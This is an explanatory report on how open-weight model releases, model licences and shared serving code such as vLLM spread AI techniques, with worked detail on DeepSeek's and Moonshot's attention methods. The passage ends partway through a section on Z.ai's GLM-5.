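# How open model weights and shared serving code spread AI techniques

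## What is published when a model is released openly

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. The parameters, or weights, are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. A computer adjusts them during training, and they determine what the model produces from a given input. A developer that keeps its weights private usually sells access instead, so customers send text to the company's servers and get text back. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) arranges the release options on a scale. At one end, models stay entirely inside the company. Others are available only through an app or a programming interface. At the other end, a few developers publish weights, training data and code with no restrictions on use. DeepSeek R1, from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, and Meta's Llama 4 fall in between because people can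 download and run them but cannot see everything that went into making them.

An open release also gives other laboratories information about how the model works, which they can use in their own models. Nobody can take that information back. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one.

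### The parts of a release

Nearly every large language model is a transformer, a type of neural network that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through many layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which a token's vector takes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each vector separately. The architecture specifies how many layers there are, how long the vectors are, which kind of attention the model uses and how the pieces connect. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that the network uses to carry out these steps.

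In the plain design, every weight takes part in processing every token, so a model twice the size needs about twice as much computation to run. A mixture of experts (MoE) avoids this by replacing the single feed-forward network in a layer with many smaller ones, the experts, and adding a router that sends each token to only a few of them. ByteByteGo's newsletter article *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape* explains that routing happens token by token and that the experts' specialities are mostly not ones a human would recognise, such as mathematics or law. An MoE model therefore has two sizes. Its total parameters determine how much memory it needs, and its active parameters, the ones that process any single token, determine how much computation it needs.

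A typical release is a folder of files on the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download. The weights make up nearly all of the folder's size. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the usual format for weights, safetensors, loads faster and more safely than the older format. People who only want to use the model mainly need the weights, but these are much less useful for copying a method, because they are very large arrays of numbers and only the arrays' names and shapes reveal anything about the design.

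The configuration file, which Hugging Face's software saves as config.json, is tiny by comparison and far more readable. In a copy of DeepSeek-R1 on Hugging Face, it lists 61 layers and vectors of 7,168 numbers. All but the first three layers have 256 experts, of which 8 process each token, plus one shared expert that processes every token. A reader can use the file to calculate how many weights the experts contain. Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million weights. With 257 experts in each of 58 layers, the total is roughly 656 billion, nearly all of the 671 billion parameters that ByteByteGo gives for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture. The nine experts that process any one token in each layer account for about 23 billion of the model's 37 billion active parameters.

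Some entries are less helpful. The line "kv_lora_rank: 512" gives the size of a compressed vector in DeepSeek's attention method, but a reader who does not know the method cannot tell from that number what the model compresses, or when. That information is in the model code, the program that carries out the architecture step by step. A laboratory with a new design can publish this code alongside the weights, as Hugging Face's *Sharing custom models* explains, so that the model runs even where the standard software does not support it. The code specifies every detail of how the model computes its output, but not how the laboratory trained the model or why it chose this design.

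The technical report is a paper in which the developer describes the model's design, training and test results. Reports vary widely in how much they explain. Alibaba's Qwen3 dropped the shared expert that its predecessor had used, and ByteByteGo notes that the report gives no reason. A rival can see from the release that a strong model works without a shared expert, but would have to run its own experiments to learn whether the change helped.

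### How a model answers a request

Inference, or serving, means running a trained model for users. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes its two phases in detail. In the first, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token of its answer. Because all the prompt's tokens are known in advance, the chip can work on them in parallel, which is what AI chips do best. In the second, decode, the model produces the rest of the answer one token at a time, since each new token depends on all those before it.

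Attention is what makes decode expensive. For each token *i* the attention step computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*, by multiplying the token's vector by three matrices of weights. Its output is a weighted average of the values of that token and all earlier ones:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{t \le i} \exp(q_i^\top k_t / \sqrt{d})}$$

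Here *d* is the length of the vectors, and *a* measures how well the query of token *i* matches the key of token *j*. To process a new token, the server needs only that token's query, but it needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. These keys and values do not change between steps, so the server computes them once and keeps them in a store called the KV cache.

The cache takes up a lot of memory. Kwon and colleagues calculate its size for OPT, an older model with 13 billion parameters. For each token, each of the model's 40 layers stores a key and a value. Each of these is 5,120 numbers at 2 bytes per number, so one token takes about 800 kilobytes. A request of 2,048 tokens can therefore fill 1.6 gigabytes, on a chip with tens of gigabytes of memory that must also hold the weights. Requests now run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, which is why much recent work on architecture aims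 to shrink the cache.

Decode also makes poor use of the chip, which does little arithmetic at each step and spends much of its time waiting for weights and cache to arrive from memory. Batching helps because the server can read the weights once for many requests. But each request needs its own cache, so memory limits the size of the batch. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20 to 38 per cent of the memory existing systems reserved for the cache held real data, because the systems set aside one continuous stretch for the longest answer a request might produce. Their solution, PagedAttention, splits the cache into small blocks that can be stored anywhere in memory, which let them serve two to four times as many requests at the same response speed.

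Scattered blocks require a kernel that can find them. A kernel is a small, highly tuned program that performs one operation on an AI chip, such as the attention formula above or matrix multiplication. Engineers often write kernels for particular chips, so a change that works well on one chip may run slowly or fail on another.

### Inference engines and new architectures

An inference engine is the software that loads the weights, forms the batches, manages the cache and calls the right kernels. Two open projects, vLLM and SGLang, serve a large share of open-weight models. vLLM began as a research system built by Kwon and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, and the PyTorch Foundation now hosts it. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) reports that by July 2026 vLLM had more than 5.6 million installs a month and supported over 1,000 architectures. SGLang belongs to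 the non-profit LMSYS and, by the project's own count, runs on more than 400,000 chips. SGLang's *Day-0 Model Support* lists models that the engine could run on the day they were released. Of the fourteen dated between July and early November 2026, twelve are mixtures of experts.

A model needs supporting code as well as published weights to be practical to serve. The configuration file names the model's architecture, and vLLM needs a matching implementation. If vLLM doesn't have one, it can use the model code from Hugging Face's Transformers library, which should reduce performance by less than 5 per cent, according to vLLM's *Supported Models*. This fallback covers only full attention and sliding-window attention, in which each token attends to a fixed number of recent tokens. A model with a new kind of attention needs new code in the engine, and often new kernels.

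Hybrid models, which combine ordinary attention layers with layers that keep a memory of fixed size, can require deep changes to serving code. PyTorch's *Hybrid Models as First-Class Citizens in vLLM* (2025) reports that in one such model, made by the chip company Nvidia, the attention cache for a text of 128,000 tokens is nearly 200 times as large as the fixed-size memory, which shows the appeal of the design. But vLLM's memory manager could not handle the two together. An early workaround set aside separate space for the fixed-size memory, and users had to guess how much. Reserving too much could crash the server, while reserving too little reduced the number of requests it handled at once. vLLM's developers eventually rebuilt the manager so that both kinds of memory share one pool. Throughput rose by 2 to 18 per cent on the Nvidia model and by up to 91 per cent on a small IBM model, although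 part of the gain came from other optimisations made at the same time.

An engine can also run a new design but lose part of its benefit. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has some layers that attend only to the last 128 tokens. Toledo, Ozeri and colleagues explain in *Serving Hybrid Models at Scale in llm-d* that an engine that treats these layers like all the others stores the full cache for them. The model still works and saves computation, but it no longer saves memory. With the proper support switched on, vLLM's estimate of how much cache it can hold rises by a factor of 1.77. SGLang's developers had to rework their cache for the same reason, with separate rules for each type of layer (LMSYS, 2026).

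Somebody has to write engine code for each new architecture, and the laboratory that designed it has a head start. It can keep the code in a private copy of the engine or contribute it to the main version of the project (known as upstreaming). In vLLM, a contribution first gets light automatic checks. Once a maintainer considers it ready, the project runs heavier tests on many types of chip, with more than 100 test jobs if the change touches important kernels. Luu reports that vLLM has issued a new release about every two weeks since November 2025, so within weeks an accepted technique can reach every user who updates.

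### Open weights and open source

Most openly released models are not "open source", though people often call them that. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also published one for AI. Under version 1.0, everyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make these freedoms usable, the developer must also provide the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system".

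Most open-weight releases fall well short of this. Their developers keep back the training data and code, as Bengio and colleagues note, and some, like Meta with Llama, also attach restrictive licences. Releasing only the weights also leaves out the environments used in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. These environments consist of code and tasks, and often simulate a setting with working tools and databases. An outsider can run the model, inspect it and train it further, but cannot repeat the process that produced it.

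Some critics think that even the OSI asks for too little, since it requires a description of the training data but not always the data itself. Schneier on Security's *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* (2024) argues that training data is the real source code of a neural network, because the data programs it. The OSI answers that requiring the data could rule out open-source AI in some fields, where the law does not allow developers to share it. This dispute matters less for the spread of methods than one might expect, because a laboratory that wants to borrow an attention design needs the model code and a decent report, and would train on its own data anyway.

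### Techniques and capabilities

A technique is a reusable method for building, training or running models. A capability is something a particular trained model can do, such as write working software or find a flaw in it. An open release can pass on both, but in different ways. vLLM's list of supported models has a single entry for DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 because they share an architecture and the same engine code runs both. R1's abilities differ because it had additional training in step-by-step reasoning, which changed its weights.

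Someone who downloads R1 gets its capabilities at once, without needing to understand its techniques. A laboratory that copies R1's architecture must still find the data, chips and money to train a model. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of training leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. But copying a technique can also improve capabilities. For example, a form of attention that needs less computation makes longer texts practical to process, and a laboratory that adopts it may well train a more capable model than it otherwise could.

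Techniques spread from one laboratory to another in two main ways. Engineers can study the configuration, model code and report, then write their own version and train a new model with it. This takes skill, and they must discover for themselves whatever the report leaves out. They can also reuse shared code, which provides the method as a working kernel or as part of an inference engine, already tested on real chips. A laboratory can support one without the other. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a discussion on the OSI's forum, participants agree that the model does not qualify as open source, but they also list the tools that DeepSeek released separately as open-source software. These include an attention kernel and a library that moves data between the chips holding different experts. Another laboratory can use either tool without using DeepSeek's weights.

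## What the licences permit and what they cannot restrict

Copyright gives the creator of a work control over copying, changing and distributing it. A licence gives other people permission to do these things, usually with conditions. An open release can have separate licences for the code and the weights. But copyright does not cover ideas, so a laboratory that reads about a method in a technical report and writes its own program for it can generally ignore the licence.

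### MIT and Apache 2.0

The MIT licence is permissive and has fewer than 200 words. Zro, a small hosting company, reproduces it in full on *Model licenses*, a page listing the terms of the models it serves. The licence gives anyone who obtains a copy of the model free permission to use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell it. The only condition is that copies and substantial portions of the model must include the copyright notice and the licence text. The final paragraph disclaims warranties and liability, so users bear the risk if the model fails.

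A company can therefore download an MIT-licensed model, train it further, keep the result secret and sell access to it without paying the developer. The requirement to include the licence notice with copies hardly affects a company that runs the model on its own servers, because its customers receive only the answers, so the company need not tell them which model it uses.

Apache 2.0 gives much the same freedoms as the MIT licence. Anyone who passes on the work must include the licence, mark the files they changed and keep the existing notices. The copyright permission is expressly perpetual and irrevocable, whereas the MIT licence does not specify a duration. Apache 2.0 also explicitly excludes any general right to use the developer's trademarks.

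The main addition in the Apache 2.0 licence, compared with the MIT licence, is a patent grant. Each contributor gives users a licence to any of its patents that its contribution would necessarily infringe. A user who sues, claiming that the work infringes a patent, loses this protection. If a laboratory reuses an Apache-licensed kernel, the company that contributed the kernel cannot later demand patent royalties for it. But the grant covers the contributed work, not the underlying method in general, so a laboratory that writes its own version from scratch may get no protection. The MIT licence does not mention patents, and lawyers disagree about how far its permission to "use" and "sell" implies a patent licence.

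### Distillation

Neither licence mentions distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, but both allow it because neither restricts what users do with a model's outputs. When DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025, it made this permission explicit by inviting people to "Distill & commercialize freely!" In the same announcement, it let customers of its paid interface train models on the answers they received. Those customers needed separate permission because they never receive the weights, so the company's terms of service govern what they do with the answers.

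DeepSeek also published six smaller models distilled from R1, and rated those with 32 and 70 billion parameters on a par with OpenAI's o1-mini. It built them on existing Qwen and Llama models, so the Llama-based ones are also subject to Meta's licence. Distillation passes on capabilities much more than techniques. The smaller model keeps its own architecture, and its engineers can't learn how to compress a KV cache by training it on R1's answers. Developers of closed models still have good reason to object to distillation. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation.

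### The licence changes of 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek released the code for V3, the model on which it built R1, under MIT but used a custom licence for the weights, as a participant in the OSI forum's discussion *DeepSeek-R1* pointed out. It put both R1's code and weights under MIT, and did the same with a later version of V3. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, credit R1 with leading many developers, especially Chinese ones, to adopt MIT or Apache 2.0 during 2025. Before that, custom licences had been popular, including those for Meta's Llama and Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

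Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence with one added condition, that very large commercial products must show the model's name to their users. The condition applies even to hosted services, which the MIT licence alone does not require to credit the model. The ScanCode LicenseDB catalogue entry *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* still classes the licence as permissive, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *7 posts tagged "janky-licenses"*, counts it among those that do not meet the OSI's definition of open source.

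Several later licences go further. They often use the figure of $20 million, but they count different revenue and demand different things.

| Model | Whose revenue counts | Threshold | Requirement above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, July 2025) | The product that uses the model | $20 million a month, or 100 million monthly users | Show the name "Kimi K2" in the product |
| Devstral 2 (Mistral, December 2025) | The whole company | $20 million a month | No rights under the licence |
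| MiniMax M3 (MiniMax, 2026) | The products and services that use the model | $20 million a year | Written permission |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, July 2026) | A company that hosts models, with its affiliates | $20 million in any 12 months | A separate agreement before any commercial use |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, August 2026) | A company that hosts models, with its affiliates | $10 billion in any 12 months | A security review by Z.ai before any commercial use |

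A multinational with a small product built on MiniMax M3 only has to send MiniMax a one-time notice and display "Built with MiniMax M3". The same company has no rights under the Devstral 2 licence, even to experiment. The M3 terms, which MiniMax posted on Hugging Face, also prohibit certain uses by users of any size, including any military purpose. A developer that sets custom terms like these may not qualify for the lighter duties that the EU gives to models under free and open-source licences.

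MiniMax's licence for its previous model, M2.7, was stricter still and required permission for every commercial use. In a discussion on Hugging Face, a MiniMax employee said that some hosts had served badly compressed versions of the company's models, or different models, under the MiniMax name, and that users had blamed MiniMax for the poor results. The employee also admitted that some colleagues had opposed releasing the weights at all. Commenters replied that MiniMax could have dealt with the bad hosts by enforcing its trademark, without restricting everybody else. They have a point, because a permissive licence would not have prevented MiniMax from enforcing its trademark. But the employee also gave "business sustainability" as a reason for the terms, and a trademark would not bring in revenue from hosts that serve the model properly.

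Google and Meta have moved towards more permissive licences. Google released its Gemma 4 models under Apache 2.0 in April 2026. Earlier versions had Google's own, more restrictive licence, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing*. Google's *Gemma 4* announcement presents the change as a response to feedback. Meta followed in August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from its larger Muse, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Saini's *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (2026) reports that Amanda Brock, who runs the industry body OpenUK, welcomed the absence of commercial restrictions but noted that Meta had released only the weights, not the training data or code.

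Brand and Lambert describe these changes as Western developers opening up while leading Chinese ones become more restrictive. Model size probably explains part of this. The Gemma 4 models are small enough for phones and workstations, and Google keeps its Gemini models closed. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. The French company Mistral released its 123-billion-parameter Devstral 2 under restrictive terms and a 24-billion-parameter version under Apache 2.0 at the same time. Developers seem to be most permissive with models that people can run themselves, where they have less hosting revenue to lose. In August, Meta promised to open its stronger Muse Spark 1.2 as well, which would weaken this pattern if the company used the same licence.

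Z.ai's two releases of August 2026 also fit the pattern. GLM-5.3 has a custom licence, while the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has a plain MIT licence. The security review applies only to GLM-5.3, though some accounts confuse the similarly named models and attach it to Flash. noze's *GLM-5.3*, which compares the two models' Hugging Face pages as they stood on 2 September, reports these licences, and Zro lists the same ones. Z.ai's *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash* also announced Flash under MIT.

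Even GLM-5.3's licence works like MIT for most companies, as noze points out, because so few have revenue above $10 billion. Those that do face an open-ended condition, because Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to conduct it. Brand and Lambert add that the licence does not define "affiliates" in English, although the equivalent term in the Chinese text has a meaning in Chinese law. A small host partly owned by a very large company might not know whether the condition applies to it.

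### What three companies may do with Kimi K3

The Kimi K3 licence, which Moonshot posted on Hugging Face, begins with a grant almost as broad as the MIT licence's. The grant covers the weights, configuration files, code and documentation. The rule requiring a separate agreement applies to companies that offer "Model as a Service", which means letting outsiders run or fine-tune a model with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. This does not include finished products that use a model only within specific features, or services that pass requests on to somebody else's model. The rule also exempts internal use and use through Moonshot's own products or its certified partners.

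Suppose a chip start-up with $8 million in yearly revenue wants to show that K3 runs well on its new chip. It can download the weights, convert them to a number format that suits the chip, write its own kernels and publish the speeds it achieves. It can give customers the adapted model if it includes the licence notice, and it can sell access to K3 over the internet. If chip sales later push its total revenue above $20 million, it needs an agreement to continue selling that access, because the threshold applies to all of the company's revenue. If it sells only chips, it needs no agreement, whatever its revenue. The start-up should still consider who owns it, since this licence does not define affiliates either.

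A large cloud host, by contrast, needs an agreement before it can offer K3, because it already sells access to other models and has billions in revenue. The rule depends on a company's business as well as how it uses K3, so the host would also need an agreement to build K3 into a paid writing assistant, even though a company with no hosting business would not. The host's own engineers may use K3 freely as long as outsiders don't get access to the model, its outputs or its capabilities. Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and geopolitics, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. It expects Moonshot to receive a share of the revenue from these agreements.

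Moonshot's attempt to earn money from American hosts through agreements also makes those hosts easier to regulate. An American company could previously serve a Chinese open-weight model without dealing with its developer. Peter Harrell, an export-control expert who served in the Biden administration, doubts that courts would let the government ban this, according to Interconnected. Downloading a model might count as an exempt transfer of information. A contract with Moonshot, however, is a transaction, and the US Commerce Department can block transactions with companies from rival countries on security grounds. Sanctions on Moonshot would also prohibit the contract. The government may not have a similar way to stop companies from hosting a model released under the MIT licence.

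The third company is a rival laboratory that sells access to its own models and earns $500 million a year. To fine-tune K3 and sell the result, it must reach an agreement with Moonshot or work through a certified partner. Composer 2, a coding model that the software company Cursor built on the earlier Kimi K2.5, is a precedent of sorts. In a public reply to reports about Composer 2, quoted by Willison, Moonshot said that Cursor had used K2.5 through the host Fireworks AI as part of an authorised partnership.

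The laboratory might instead want to train its own commercial model on K3's answers. The licence does not mention this practice, known as distillation. But producing the answers means using K3 for a commercial purpose, and the exemption for internal use excludes anything that makes K3's "underlying capabilities" available to outsiders. On the most natural reading, the laboratory needs an agreement for this too. Its position would be stronger if it trained on answers published by somebody else, because it would not have used K3 itself.

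A laboratory that must negotiate to sell K3 can still use K3's attention design without asking anybody. It can read the technical report, write its own code and train a new model, and it can run K3 internally to study how the design behaves. If it copies K3's model code into its own product, the licence comes with the code, but it may not need to copy anything. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that Moonshot also open-sourced attention kernels and a communication library for mixtures of experts, so the laboratory can build a competitor to K3 with Moonshot's published methods and some of its tools.

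### Why methods escape the licence

Copyright protects the expression of an idea, such as the text of a report or the code of a kernel, but not the idea itself. Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act excludes procedures, processes and methods of operation, and the TRIPS agreement, which binds members of the World Trade Organization, contains a similar rule. In *Baker v. Selden* (1879), Charles Selden had published a book explaining a new bookkeeping system, and his widow sued a man who sold account books based on a similar system. The US Supreme Court held that copyright in the book gave no control over the system. Likewise, DeepSeek's copyright in an attention kernel does not stop another laboratory from compressing its own KV cache.

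Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers weights at all, because an automatic process sets them and US copyright law requires a human author. If it does not, conditions like Moonshot's have to rest on contract law, and a company that got the files from somebody else without accepting the licence might not be bound by them. The legal basis for controlling resale is therefore less secure than it appears from the licences.

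Patents are the main way to restrict the use of a method, because they can cover it even when a rival writes all of its own code. A developer must usually apply before publishing the method, although the United States allows applications up to a year afterwards, and a decision may take years. Once a method is public, nobody else can validly patent it as a new invention. Mathematics alone cannot be patented, but a specific technical way of carrying out a computation sometimes can. Google received a US patent on the transformer's attention-based design in 2019, and its competitors have continued to build large language models from transformers. However, a patent owner that has tolerated such use can still decide to enforce its patent later.

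Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash combines methods from Moonshot and DeepSeek. Raschka, in *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, counts 34 layers that use Kimi Delta Attention, Moonshot's method with a fixed-size memory. Another 11 use DeepSeek's methods for compressing the cache and choosing which earlier tokens to read. Z.ai also adopted DeepSeek's way of passing information between layers along parallel streams. In its documentation, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, Z.ai describes its own addition, which combines the vectors used to choose tokens in groups of four, producing one vector per group. Z.ai released the whole model under the MIT licence about a month after Moonshot published K3 on much stricter terms.

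Moonshot had already published Kimi Delta Attention in 2025, with a smaller model called Kimi Linear, so Z.ai did not need K3 to learn about it. The example therefore does not cleanly test whether the K3 licence slows the spread of methods, but it does show that Moonshot could not take the method back by restricting a later model. Newer ideas in K3 could still spread more slowly if cautious legal departments keep engineers away from its code, or if fewer outside engineers work with the model because fewer companies can sell it.

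The evidence that restrictive terms slow resale is also mixed. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Willison found seven providers offering it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. Most charged the same as Moonshot. The licence did not keep hosts away, though it required the larger ones to reach an agreement first. MiniMax's terms may have had more effect, since NVIDIA's *MiniMax-M3* page describes the model as ready for non-commercial use and offers it as a trial service. By noze's count, people had downloaded GLM-5.3-Flash nearly five times as often as GLM-5.3 by 2 September. But Flash has fewer than half as many parameters and is much easier to run, so the licence may have had little to do with the difference.

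A restrictive licence probably does more to control who sells a model than who learns from it. A developer that wants to keep a method to itself has to keep it secret. Secrecy works well for training data and reinforcement learning but badly for the architecture of an open-weight model, because nobody can run the weights without code that implements it.

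## How a published architecture reaches other laboratories' models

A licence cannot stop a rival from reusing a published method, but the rival's engineers still have to understand the method, adapt it to their own model and chips, and then train with it. How long this takes depends on what the method changes. DeepSeek and Moonshot have published three ways to make attention more efficient, DeepSeek has changed how a model's layers connect, and Nvidia has redesigned the experts in a mixture of experts. Other laboratories now use each of these five methods.

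### Multi-head latent attention

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) with its V2 model in May 2024 to shrink the KV cache, which holds the keys and values a server stores for each token. An attention layer normally has many "heads" that run in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads per layer, and each head's value vector has 128 numbers. With ordinary attention and keys of the same length, a server would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per layer for every token.

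With MLA, the server stores one short vector that contains enough information to rebuild all the keys and values. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek gives the main steps as follows:

$$c_t = W^{DKV} h_t, \qquad k_t^{C} = W^{UK} c_t, \qquad v_t^{C} = W^{UV} c_t$$

The matrix $W^{DKV}$ compresses the token's vector $h_t$, which has 7,168 numbers, into a latent vector $c_t$ of 512 numbers. This length appears in the configuration file as "kv_lora_rank: 512". The other two matrices expand $c_t$ into keys and values for all 128 heads.

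Rebuilding every earlier key for each new token would be slow, but the server can avoid it. Comparing a query $q$ with a rebuilt key gives the same result as transforming the query and comparing it with the latent vector directly:

$$q^\top (W^{UK} c_t) = \big((W^{UK})^\top q\big)^\top c_t$$

So the server transforms each new query once and leaves the cache compressed. Position information complicates this, because many models mark a token's position by rotating its queries and keys by an angle that depends on that position. A rotation between the query and $W^{UK}$ would change from token to token, so the server could no longer transform the query only once. DeepSeek therefore leaves the main keys unrotated and adds a small rotated key of 64 numbers, which all the heads share.

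The cache then holds 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per layer for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, and each number takes 2 bytes, which gives these totals:

| Attention method | Numbers per token in each layer | Cache per token | Cache for 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 128 heads | 32,768 | 4.0 MB | 524 GB |
| Grouped-query, 8 groups | 2,048 | 250 KB | 33 GB |
| MLA | 576 | 70 KB | 9.2 GB |

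The first row overstates MLA's advantage, because few developers would build a large model with ordinary attention now. Many use grouped-query attention, an older method in which several heads share one key and one value. MLA's cache is 57 times smaller than the cache for ordinary attention, but only 3.6 times smaller than a grouped-query cache with eight groups.

### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

MLA makes each cache entry smaller, but every new token still attends to all the earlier ones. DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), which DeepSeek released with an experimental model, V3.2-Exp, in September 2025, limits how many it attends to. A small scoring network, the indexer, first rates each earlier token *s* for the new token *t*. DeepSeek gives the formula in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025):

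$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j=1}^{H} w_{t,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(q_{t,j}^\top k_s)$$

The queries and keys here belong to the indexer and are separate from those of the main attention. ReLU sets negative results to zero, and the weights *w* set how much each of the indexer's *H* heads counts. The model picks the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and runs the main attention on those alone.

With DSA, a new token at the end of a 131,072-token text attends to one position in 64, so the main attention reads about 144 megabytes of cache instead of 9.2 gigabytes. The saving over the whole text is smaller because tokens near the beginning have few predecessors to skip. To process the whole text, ordinary attention makes about 8.6 billion comparisons per head in each layer, while DSA makes about 266 million, or 32 times fewer.

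DSA does not save memory. The server must keep the whole cache, since a later token may select any part of it, and must also store the indexer's keys. The indexer also scores every earlier token, so its work still grows with the square of the text's length. Each comparison takes little compute, but *IndexCache* (2026) reports that the indexer accounts for a significant fraction of the total attention computation in long texts. Z.ai, which later adopted DSA, estimates that DSA cuts attention computation by a factor of 1.5 to 2 for long sequences, far less than the factor of 64 might suggest.

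DeepSeek added DSA to a model it had already trained. It first froze everything except the indexer, which it trained for 1,000 steps on 2.1 billion tokens to predict which tokens the full attention weighted most. It then turned on token selection and trained the whole model on another 943.7 billion tokens. The resulting model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, performed about as well as its predecessor on most tests. A laboratory that already has an MLA model can therefore add DSA without training a new model from scratch.

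### Kimi Delta Attention

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, took a different approach at Moonshot. In most layers, their Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) replaces the growing cache with a memory of fixed size. The memory for each head is a matrix *S*, and the model updates it with every token. Rearranged from the version in *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) to show the separate steps, the update is:

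$$\tilde S = \mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)\, S_{t-1}, \qquad S_t = \tilde S + \beta_t\, k_t\, (v_t - \tilde S^\top k_t)^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t$$

The model first fades the old memory by multiplying each row by its own factor from the list $\alpha_t$. It then looks up the new key $k_t$ in the faded memory, which returns $\tilde S^\top k_t$, and compares the result with the new value $v_t$. It changes the memory in proportion to the difference, scaled by $\beta_t$. Finally, it uses the query $q_t$ to read its output from the updated memory.

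An earlier method, Gated DeltaNet, works the same way but fades the whole memory at a single rate. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that KDA's separate rates let it keep some features while quickly forgetting others. The correction strength $\beta_t$ is still one number for each head.

A matrix of fixed size can't store every detail of a very long text. Moonshot therefore uses about one MLA layer, which can look up any earlier token, for every three KDA layers. Only about a quarter of the layers keep a growing cache, so the cache is up to 75 per cent smaller. Zhang and colleagues tested the design in a model with 48 billion total and 3 billion active parameters. It outscored a version trained in the same way with MLA in every layer, and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context.

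### Hyper-connections and LatentMoE

In most transformers, each layer adds its output to its input and passes on the sum, so information from early layers can travel through the network largely unchanged. In 2024 researchers at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, proposed hyper-connections, which replace this single stream with several parallel ones:

$$X_{l+1} = H^{res} X_l + (H^{post})^\top F(H^{pre} X_l)$$

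$X_l$ now contains *n* vectors (typically four) instead of one. $H^{pre}$ combines them into an input for the layer *F*, $H^{post}$ distributes the layer's output among the vectors, and $H^{res}$ mixes the vectors with each other. The model learns all three.

The mixing causes trouble in deep networks because the signal passes through one $H^{res}$ after another, so even slight amplification compounds. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a 27-billion-parameter model with hyper-connections at DeepSeek, and its training error jumped at around step 12,000. The combined mixing could amplify a signal by a factor of up to about 3,000.

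Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, requires every entry of $H^{res}$ to be at least zero and every row and column to add up to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, which cannot exceed the largest of them. The product of two such matrices is another of the same kind, so this limit holds through any number of layers. To get such a matrix, the model makes all the entries positive and then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. The resulting matrix meets the requirement only approximately, but the maximum amplification fell to about 1.6.

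Most of the improvement in test scores came from ByteDance's original idea. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 43.8 with ordinary connections, 48.9 with hyper-connections and 51.0 with DeepSeek's version. On the mathematics test MATH, DeepSeek's version scored 26.0, slightly below the original's 26.4. DeepSeek mainly contributed stability, along with efficient code that kept the extra training time to 6.7 per cent. It later used the method in its V4 models, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes.

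Nvidia's LatentMoE compresses each token's vector before it reaches the experts and expands their combined output afterwards. In *LatentMoE*, Elango, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) observe that a server handling a few requests spends most of its time reading expert weights from memory, while one handling many spends most of its time sending vectors between chips. Shorter vectors reduce both times. If the vectors are half as long, the model can have twice as many experts and use twice as many for each token with little change in either. Elango and colleagues found that this improved accuracy in models of up to 95 billion parameters, and Nvidia adopted LatentMoE for its Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra models.

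### Fitting DeepSeek's attention into GLM-5

Z.ai's technical report *GLM-5* (2026) is unusually informative about what adopting a method involves. GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model, uses MLA and DSA, both of which Z.ai's engineers credit to DeepSeek. They had to adapt MLA, while DSA worked with DeepSeek's two-stage training procedure.

The first problem with MLA appeared in training. Z.ai trains with Muon, an optimiser (the procedure that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights). With Muon, the standard version of MLA scored 48.9 on BBH, while grouped-query attention scored 53.3. On the coding test HumanEval, MLA scored 33.5 and grouped-query attention 38.5. DeepSeek had trained V3 with a different optimiser, AdamW, so nobody could have learned of this problem from the V3 report.

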